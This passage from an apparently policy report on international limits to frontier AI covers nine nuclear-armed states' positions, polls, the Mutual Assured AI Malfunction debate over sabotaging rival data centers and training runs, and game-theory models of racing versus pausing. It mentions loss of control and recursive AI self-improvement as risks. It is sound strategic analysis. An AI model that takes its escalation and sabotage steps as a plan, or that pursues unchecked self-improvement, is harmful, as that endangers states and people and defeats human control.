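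Russian diplomats make a similar argument about procedure. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said in July that states must discuss AI within the UN and avoid closed formats, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in October he also called for respect for sovereign equality and non-interference. At the Security Council in September, Russia's deputy representative said that human control matters most but that each state should set its own controls, according to Xinhua's account of the meeting.

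These statements are more about who should make the rules than about how capable AI should be. Russian developers are behind the frontier, so a limit at today's level would hardly restrict them at first. Russia might still refuse the limit if the United States and China wrote it and then asked Russia to sign it.

Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, sounds more favourable to an agreement but less hopeful of getting one. In September, according to Kommersant, he wrote that countries should obviously agree on common principles for regulating AI, and that humanity would have some chance of controlling it only if they did. But he expected corporate greed and human passions to prevent this, leaving people to count on the mercy of the winner. Medvedev often makes provocative statements and does not set policy, so his remarks are weak evidence that Russia would sign anything.

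Putin's warnings about foreign AI suggest what he fears. He said Russia must not end up in a position where someone presses a "button" and everything stops working, or where foreigners secretly run software in their own interests. He also said nobody must ever use new technologies against Russia. These warnings are all about hostile acts, so a rival could train a very capable model without doing anything Putin warned against. But Russia might come to see the model itself as a threat if its commanders believed that a foreign system could disable their nuclear forces without warning.

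Putin also said that having the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. A leader who believed this would tolerate considerable AI capability in a rival. But the view is also convenient for Putin, since Russia lacks the latest generation.

### Britain, France and the European Union

France came closest of the Security Council's five permanent members to endorsing restraint in AI development when the council met in September. According to Xinhua, its foreign minister said that AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write rules together at the UN. A government that took the limit on pace literally would have to delay some models. It would also need a way to measure people's understanding of the risks, and the minister did not offer one.

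France's stated policy is milder. On 9 November it signed the Paris Call with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. France is the only nuclear-armed state among the signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Whether such standards blocked a dangerous model would depend on how strict the national authority was.

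The Élysée's official version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where the signatories say results are urgent. Canada's official version of the same sentence leaves verification out. That may be an editing slip, but the difference makes the declaration poor evidence that all the signatories want outside checks.

France's earlier conduct is another reason to be cautious about its speeches. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that France almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken the rules on powerful models, and that it has played down the gravest risks while signing declarations about them. France, Germany and the European Commission then announced plans for a European Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG describes as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. A French government that funds such a project and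 has a national champion in Mistral would probably resist a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. France also worries about losing access to frontier models. Macron welcomed the American recognition in June that these models can be dangerous, but called the ban on foreign users "strictly nationalist".

The EU's institutions have gone slightly further than France towards capability limits. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify standards and bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The call names no threshold and would not oblige anyone to stop at one, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explains. No nuclear-armed state was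 reported among the signatories at the launch. Von der Leyen's signature suggests the Commission's direction but does not commit France.

Britain has concentrated on safety rules and testing. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that governments must ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that people can enjoy AI's full benefits only if it is regulated. Britain hosted the 2023 summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states signed it (the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Israel). The signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks but did not limit AI capability.

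In November 2026 Britain joined the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led arrangement on sensitive technologies and supply chains. That decision and Britain's dependence on American models and chips suggest that it would be reluctant to back a limit that the United States opposed. Neither fact shows how much capability Britain would want to keep if the United States agreed to a limit.

### India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

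India's clearest document on the subject is its technology ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation should generally take priority over caution. The guidelines are advice for domestic policy, and India might treat a security treaty differently, but the principle is a poor starting point for negotiating a low cap on AI capability. India also joined the San Francisco Declaration and, like Britain, France and Japan, was absent from the Call for Control at its launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

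Israel joined the San Francisco Declaration too. Its 2023 policy on AI regulation, subtitled "Responsible Innovation", favours flexible rules for each sector over one general AI law. Pakistan's 2025 national AI policy is mainly a plan for training, research and adoption. North Korean state media reported in September 2025 that Kim Jong Un, while watching drone tests, had called the rapid development of AI a top priority. None of these documents specifies a level of AI capability that the state would insist on or refuse to tolerate.

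A UN vote put all nine states on record, though only on weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and North Korea abstained. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on such weapons, in 2013. As the weaker side in its rivalry with India, it has an interest in restraining military AI, which might also lead it to support limits on development. The vote itself shows only that the nine states disagreed even about requesting a report on one use of AI.

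### What the evidence suggests for each state

The estimates below rest on these statements and on each state's circumstances. Strong evidence means that a leader has repeatedly addressed AI development itself and that the government has acted consistently with those statements. Moderate evidence means that statements or spending support the estimate but don't specify a capability level. Weak evidence means that the estimate rests mainly on the state's general interests.

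| State | Likely minimum acceptable capability | Evidence for the minimum | Likely retaliation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whatever keeps it ahead of China. The present administration accepts no ceiling | Strong until the administration or its policy changes | Perhaps the point at which China overtakes it, with economic measures much earlier |
| China | Today's models and freedom to spread them, probably with the same limit for the United States | Moderate | Above the hacking ability of Claude Mythos |
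| Russia | Its own foundation models under its own rules | Moderate | AI that could disable its infrastructure or nuclear forces |
| United Kingdom | Access to leading American models | Weak | Unknown |
| France | Freedom to train European models near the frontier | Moderate | Unknown |
| India | Its own models for domestic use, stronger than today's | Weak | Perhaps Chinese or Pakistani AI that threatened its nuclear forces |
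| Israel | Military and intelligence AI better than its neighbours' | Weak | Perhaps an enemy's AI that threatened its survival |
| Pakistan | Use of models that others publish | Weak | Perhaps Indian AI that could find and destroy its arsenal |
| North Korea | Use of others' models, especially for hacking and weapons | Weak | Perhaps AI that threatened its leadership or arsenal |

The evidence for every entry in the last column is weak. The entries for China and Russia draw on what officials have said they fear, but those for the last four states are little more than guesses about what a government with a small arsenal would worry about. Some of these fears also don't correspond to a level of capability. For example, Pakistan would care whether Indian AI could locate mobile missile launchers, and a specialised system might do that with far less training compute than a frontier model.

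### Public opinion on slowing AI

Several polls have asked people in the United States and Britain about slowing or stopping AI. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, and 72% preferred to slow down AI development while 8% preferred to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted developers either to wait until they could prove superhuman AI safe and controllable before building it, or never to build it. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

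Campaigners commissioned all three polls. People who tell a pollster they want a slowdown may not care enough to vote on it, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned letting China catch up or waiting longer for new medicines. The polls predate the AI security incidents of 2026, which may have raised support for limits.

The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in 2025, including the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The American figure was 50%, among the highest. Concern about AI in daily life is different from support for a limit on development, so the survey is only indirect evidence of whether people in France, India and Israel would support one.

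None of these four surveys covered China, Russia, Pakistan or North Korea. Pollsters can work in the first three, although people in China and Russia may hesitate to contradict official policy. Nobody can conduct an independent poll in North Korea. Even in the United States, where the data are best, public opinion has so far been a poor guide to government policy. A majority of Americans in these polls wanted restraint, but their president promises the opposite.

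### Why governments' private limits may differ

In a negotiation, a state can exaggerate how much capability it needs, then give up the excess in return for concessions. It can also understate how much capability it would tolerate in a rival, which may frighten the rival into slowing down. Trump's blanket refusal could be sincere, or it could be a way to win concessions in return for American participation. The Los Angeles Times describes a Chinese version of the tactic, in which Beijing secures easier terms by saying that it is behind the United States. American officials now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again in talks on cybersecurity under President Obama. China really is behind in AI, though, so the claim alone doesn't show whether Beijing is using the tactic again.

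Governments sometimes make agreements that never appear in a published text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Outsiders know about the agreement only because Bessent mentioned it, and the Chinese version may differ. The lack of a public position on capability limits is therefore weak evidence that two governments have not discussed them.

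Officials within one government also want different things. China's security minister wants protection from American models, while its diplomats complain that others exaggerate the dangers of AI. In *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most capable models. That would depart from the open sharing that Xi promotes abroad. Reddy thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to limit development, because neither believes it can risk losing the race. He sees more room for cooperation on incident reports, common testing methods and rules on who may use the most capable models.

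Positions can also change quickly. Sullivan said the Trump administration had shown little interest in talking to China about AI until Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026, and that its attitude changed within weeks. By September the president was denouncing international control while his officials negotiated a channel for AI emergencies. An estimate of the American position from March would have been out of date by May, and a single serious incident could also make the estimates in the table obsolete.

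## Allowing for threats of sabotage and retaliation

A government that rejects a deal can usually carry on as before, but a nuclear-armed state that rejects a deal on AI could instead attack its rival's AI projects, and the rival could retaliate. A leading state therefore risks more by refusing a limit, because its rivals may destroy its project before it is finished. The threat of sabotage also gives influence to states with little AI of their own. Russia, for example, has few data centers to give up, but it could offer not to attack American ones. Bluffing also becomes more dangerous, because a state's rivals may ignore a real warning after a few false ones.

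A state that is pulling ahead can promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was far stronger than everyone else. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, and because of it, the state's rivals may prefer to act while they still can.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to restrain states

The best-known strategy built on such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, and that expecting sabotage will discourage states from trying to build it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

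They argue that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would have reason to fear the project whether or not that state could control the AI. Losing control would put every country in danger. A state that kept control could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including ways to find submarines and mobile missile launchers or to shoot down almost every incoming missile. Other nuclear-armed states could then no longer count on being able to retaliate.

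The danger could also grow quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. An initial lead of a few months could then become decisive.

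Hendrycks and colleagues order a threatened state's possible responses by escalation. The state would begin by spying, then covertly interfere with its rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers or their power supply, first by hacking and then by physical force. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

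The owner of a data center could do little to protect it. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, and that states need only recognise it, without signing a treaty.

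Under this proposal, governments would make the arrangement safer by telling one another which actions would provoke which responses, and by building large data centers far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centers. This agreement would be modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

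Inspection is the path to an agreement. A state that could sabotage a rival's data centers has leverage to demand access to them, and the rival has a reason to agree, because inspectors could confirm that a site was only running ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will end with states developing superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits. They reject a purely voluntary halt because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also deny calling for attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence.

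History gives some support to the idea that a state might attack a rival's AI programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases show that fear of a rising rival makes leaders consider striking first, but they don't show that leaders would do it.

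### Whether a rival could tell when to act

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Hendrycks has suggested intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the AI research, as a red line. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since a rival that waited until then might have little time to respond. The leading state could also approach the line in steps so small that none of them seemed to justify an attack. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training.

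Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state would already need something like an inspection to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks the state could get around this only by threatening broader targets to win access, which MIRI considers close to blackmail.

In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to disrupt it. It also argues that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. If other communication failed, a state could use minor sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone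 too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because a government that blacked out another country would know it had done something hostile, whereas AI companies move toward automated research in the normal course of business. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and think this is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. No state is publicly known to have attacked a data center in response. Vague threats may still make a government cautious, but it would not know from them which training run to cancel.

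MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Those are easier to observe, but a line that early would require states to give up some useful AI. A treaty limit on training compute would serve a similar purpose, because every party would know in advance which training runs the others considered forbidden.

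Spies can also misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American analysts might notice China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Something like the second mistake happened on a small scale in January 2025, when the efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. A government that fears missing a breakthrough may attack on thin evidence, and a rival that knows this has a reason to attack first.

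Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but is a less convincing reason to think MAIM would solve it. Satellite images can be used to measure a data center, but they don't show which models are training inside. The inspections that would help most require cooperation, and threats could make a government less willing to cooperate.

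### Whether the threat would stop a project

An attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would treat China's threats of sabotage as a bluff.

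Even without that danger, leaders might lack the will to carry out the threat. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this possibility, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This argument is more reassuring about states that have accepted a limit than about states still racing.

An attack might achieve little. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In a few tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of rival governments, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects without halting either. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, judges that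 neither the United States nor China could physically strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Mazarr and two colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, have identified a further weakness. A state that voluntarily stops its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails. To change that calculation, the rival would have to threaten something worse, such as damage to targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, in which the threat is only that the forbidden act will fail. MIRI warns that punishment is usually more likely than denial to cause escalation.

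Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. If it kept going after several rounds of minor sabotage and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures. This defence is plausible but more modest than the original paper's claim that a racing state "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". A delay of several months might still be very useful to governments that used the time to negotiate.

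One of the critics has put numbers on the dispute. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
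| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these together gives about a 25% chance that events follow the pattern MAIM predicts. The figures are personal judgements. If all three were ten percentage points lower, the chance would be 15%, and if they were all ten points higher, it would be 39%. Few governments would want to rely on such odds for their security. But the first two claims alone imply about a 42% chance of large-scale sabotage, which is too high for a leading state to ignore.

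### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoid attention, ready to start a conflict over evidence it might have misunderstood. A state that believed it was close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, since superintelligence might let it prevent the attack altogether.

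Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race, and that a state seeking total dominance is the real aggressor. They also argue that without agreed steps between spying and war, frightened governments would improvise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, partly support them, arguing that both a deterrence regime and an unrestrained race raise the risk of escalation. But they expect any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects harder to find and disrupt.

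The two sides disagree about whether to protect data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, so that no rival could hope to gain from an attack. He would combine this with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence about each other's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making AI systems resilient, partly because doing so would not disrupt American progress.

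Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Strategists generally thought that protecting missiles was stabilising, because a state could still retaliate after an attack, and that protecting cities was destabilising, because a state with safe cities might be tempted to strike first. Mazarr treats data centers like the missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat them more like the cities. Which comparison fits better depends on how suddenly AI will confer power. If it does so gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, protecting data centers removes a temptation to attack and threatens nobody in particular. If a single project could disarm every rival within a year, protecting it would take away the rivals' last chance to stop it.

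An agreement on capability would make the choice less important. If states could confirm that nobody was near such a breakthrough, they could protect their ordinary data centers without alarming anyone. But protecting them before reaching an agreement would also make a later agreement harder to check, since inspectors would have to find hidden and dispersed sites.

### What changes with nine nuclear-armed states

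Most of this debate assumes two states, the United States and China. With more states involved, a leading state has to keep its AI below the level that would provoke any rival able to attack it, so the least tolerant of those rivals effectively sets the limit. For example, China might tolerate an American model that Russia would not.

Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage others, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China that ignored Russia could therefore settle the race between the two leading AI powers and still leave both exposed to attack.

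Mistakes also become more likely when more states are involved. Suppose that China, Russia and North Korea each had a 5% chance per year (a figure invented for illustration) of wrongly concluding that an American project was about to threaten its survival, and of attacking it. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be about 14%. Real mistakes would not be fully independent, since a single false report could alarm all three states at once.

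Negotiators cannot rely on asking each state for its threshold, because a government may bluff or may not have decided on one. The United States has experience with deterrence in other fields, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that no American office is responsible for extending it to threats against AI. If Washington has not worked out how it would respond to an attack on its own data centers, a rival can hardly predict that response.

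Identifying the attacker also becomes harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a state from racing whoever the saboteur might be. They are right about the decision to race, but attribution still matters after an attack. If the United States lost a major training run to a Russian operation and blamed China, it might retaliate against the wrong country. A third state might even arrange an attack to cause that mistake. Training runs also fail without sabotage, which gives saboteurs cover and could lead a government to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

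The nine states would have different options. The United States, China and Russia could respond to a rival at almost any level, from spying to nuclear war. Pakistan probably could not sustain a hacking campaign against well-defended Indian data centers, so if India built AI that could locate Pakistan's missiles, Pakistan would have few options between a diplomatic protest and military force. A nuclear threat over a data center would be hard to believe, but India could not dismiss it entirely, because Pakistan might believe the survival of its arsenal was at stake. North Korea has the hackers, but if the hacking failed, it would have few other options short of military force.

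A weaker state might instead make its nuclear forces quicker to fire. Rendall and colleagues point out that handing launch decisions to machines might appeal to states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand". A state that did this out of fear of its rival's AI would put every other country at greater risk, even if it never attacked a data center.

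### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say the two are structured differently. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr thinks this reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful, which was that neither superpower could gain by striking first. Wildeford and Delaney list further differences, several of which appear in this table.

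| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous |
| What rivals can count | Warheads, missiles and submarines, at least roughly | Chips and data centers, but not the abilities of the models |
| Who is responsible | Usually clear from where the missiles came | May stay unknown, especially after hacking |
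| What the response does | Almost certainly devastates the attacker | Delays the project by an uncertain amount |
| Whether the threat is widely understood | Yes, after decades of practice | Not yet |

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the ability to retaliate matters so much in the nuclear case. Let p be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can respond, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The attacker does better to strike than to wait only if the prize is worth more than

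V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by mounting a strike and another 100 if it fails. To break even, it would need to gain about 12 units from success if its chance of succeeding were 90%, and 910 if its chance were 10%. As the chance of success approaches zero, the gain required grows without limit. The nuclear-armed states spent heavily on submarines and mobile launchers to keep their enemies' chance of success low.

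The same paper assumes that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate and waiting would not protect it. MAIM is meant to make up for this lack of deterrence by harming the leader before the race ends. How much deterrence would be lost depends on whether AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right and governments believe him, ordinary nuclear deterrence would survive and they would have much less reason to sabotage anyone. If he is right but governments doubt him, they could still sabotage a rival out of mistaken fear.

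The nuclear standoff is messier than the comparison suggests. Countries have misread warnings of attack, and the United States and Russia no longer exchange official data on their forces. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that MAD has held even though its assumptions have often not fully held. But states had decades to learn how nuclear deterrence worked, and they may have much less time to learn about AI.

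### How a leading state could show restraint

A leading state could try to convince others that they have nothing to fear from it, instead of answering their threats with its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The paper adapts a model that political scientists use to study threats in a crisis.

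The model has a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gains its advantage. If the rival attacks, each side loses c. If the rival waits and the leader turns out to be aggressive, the leader gains V(D) by exploiting its advantage and the rival loses V(B), which is more than c. So the rival should attack if it thinks the probability of exploitation is greater than c / V(B). If it regards domination as ten times worse than a war now, it should attack once that probability exceeds 10%.

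The leader therefore needs a signal that brings the rival's estimate below this level. Spending a large sum to prove its good intentions, for example on technical work to make its AI respect other countries' sovereignty, would not distinguish it from an aggressive leader. An aggressive leader would gladly spend the same amount, because it also wants to avoid an attack and has even more to gain from its advantage later. Regular future payments would fail for the same reason if the leader makes them regardless of how it behaves.

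A public promise works better in principle, because the leader is penalized only if it breaks the promise. In the model, an aggressive leader keeps its word if the penalty is at least V(D), the whole gain from exploitation. Damage to its reputation would probably be far too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would care less about what other governments thought.

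The penalty for breaking the promise could instead be the loss of something valuable that the leader had deposited with a third party. Patell and Guest suggest housing many AI chips in another country, where the leader could still use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit might have to be enormous to matter to a country that superintelligence had made rich. The leader might also be strong enough to take the deposit back, although it would then have to act against the host and the victim at the same time.

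Rivals would be most fully reassured if AI systems could not be exploited against them, for example because the systems lacked the most threatening abilities or refused to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. Even an AI that looked harmless could contribute to research that later produced weapons, or help build a successor without the safeguards.

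All these signals weaken over time. A sum that looks large today may be trivial to a country with far more powerful AI, and a restrained government may lose an election or change its mind once it has the power to dominate. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems. They conclude that the leading country could hardly reassure a rival that was already certain the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

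Real governments are less certain, which makes the task easier. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives the first a probability of 50%, and each of the others 50% if those before it hold. It would then put the chance of exploitation at 12.5%, just above the 10% threshold in the earlier example. If diplomacy and new legal checks on the use of force reduced the last probability to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and the rival would have no reason to attack. Small measures could therefore prevent an attack when a rival is close to its threshold, though the leader would not know how close it was.

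The same reassurance has to convince every rival, including the one that fears domination most. The most useful promise to a nuclear-armed state would concern its arsenal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes controls built into AI hardware that could assure other states that a country's AI projects would not undermine their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifted in other ways. Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several years to develop. President Trump's promises to win the AI race make such reassurance harder to believe in the meantime. A shared limit on capability would require less trust, because rivals would only need to check that a state had not built the dangerous AI, not predict what its future leaders would do with it.

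## Testing whether one limit could suit every state

Once negotiators have estimated each state's minimum acceptable capability and retaliation threshold, they can check whether any single limit would suit every state. That check treats the estimates as fixed, but a government's position depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, helps explain when a state would rather accept a limit than race. Most of these models include only two states, usually representing the United States and China.

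### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think limits on AI are hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that this description fits only if governments consider the danger small compared with the prize.

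In the model, two states each choose careful or accelerated development of AGI without knowing the other's choice. The state that gets AGI first receives a payoff w, and the other receives a smaller payoff l. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful state has a smaller chance, x. If either state accelerates, each state's payoff falls by c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

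The table shows one state's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost, using the invented values w = 10, l = 2 and x = 25%.

| What the two states do | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| This state accelerates, its rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| This state is careful, its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

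When the cost is 1, a state scores higher by accelerating, whether its rival is careful (7 rather than 6) or accelerates too (5 rather than 3). Both states therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. When the cost is 3, a state does best by matching its rival. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are then both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. This is a trust game, which economists also call a coordination game or a stag hunt.

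Accelerating against a careful rival raises a state's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(w − l), which is 2 in this example. The states face a prisoner's dilemma if the cost c is below that amount and a trust game if it is above. A state also needs less trust when c is higher. If c is 3, the state should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to be careful too. If c were 10, a likelihood of 20% would be enough.

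Abraham and colleagues also study a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the states earn smaller returns from AI until it does. In the example with a cost of 1, if each state sticks to one speed and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns a state at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, mutual care has to earn at least 1 more. States would therefore find it easier to keep to a limit while AGI seemed distant than when they thought it was close.

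*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. The paper argues that if both assumptions hold, racing also makes great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely, so a government that cares about survival should prefer mutual restraint.

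### When a pause serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a pause to serve both states. Each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Four quantities affect the choice:

- The capability gap is the leading state's head start, with 0 meaning that the two are equal.
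- The winner's advantage is how much better the winner does than the loser, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control falls on both states. The model measures it against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1, and the cost can be much greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more of it there is, the less a head start or a faster pace helps.

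Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The 15% is their judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, not a measurement of the risk. The median estimate for human extinction in those surveys was around 5%, but many respondents gave higher odds for a broader range of catastrophes.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), each state has a 50% chance of a safe win if both pause. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of a safe win to 69.5%, but also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The extra 19.5 percentage points are worth that risk only if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

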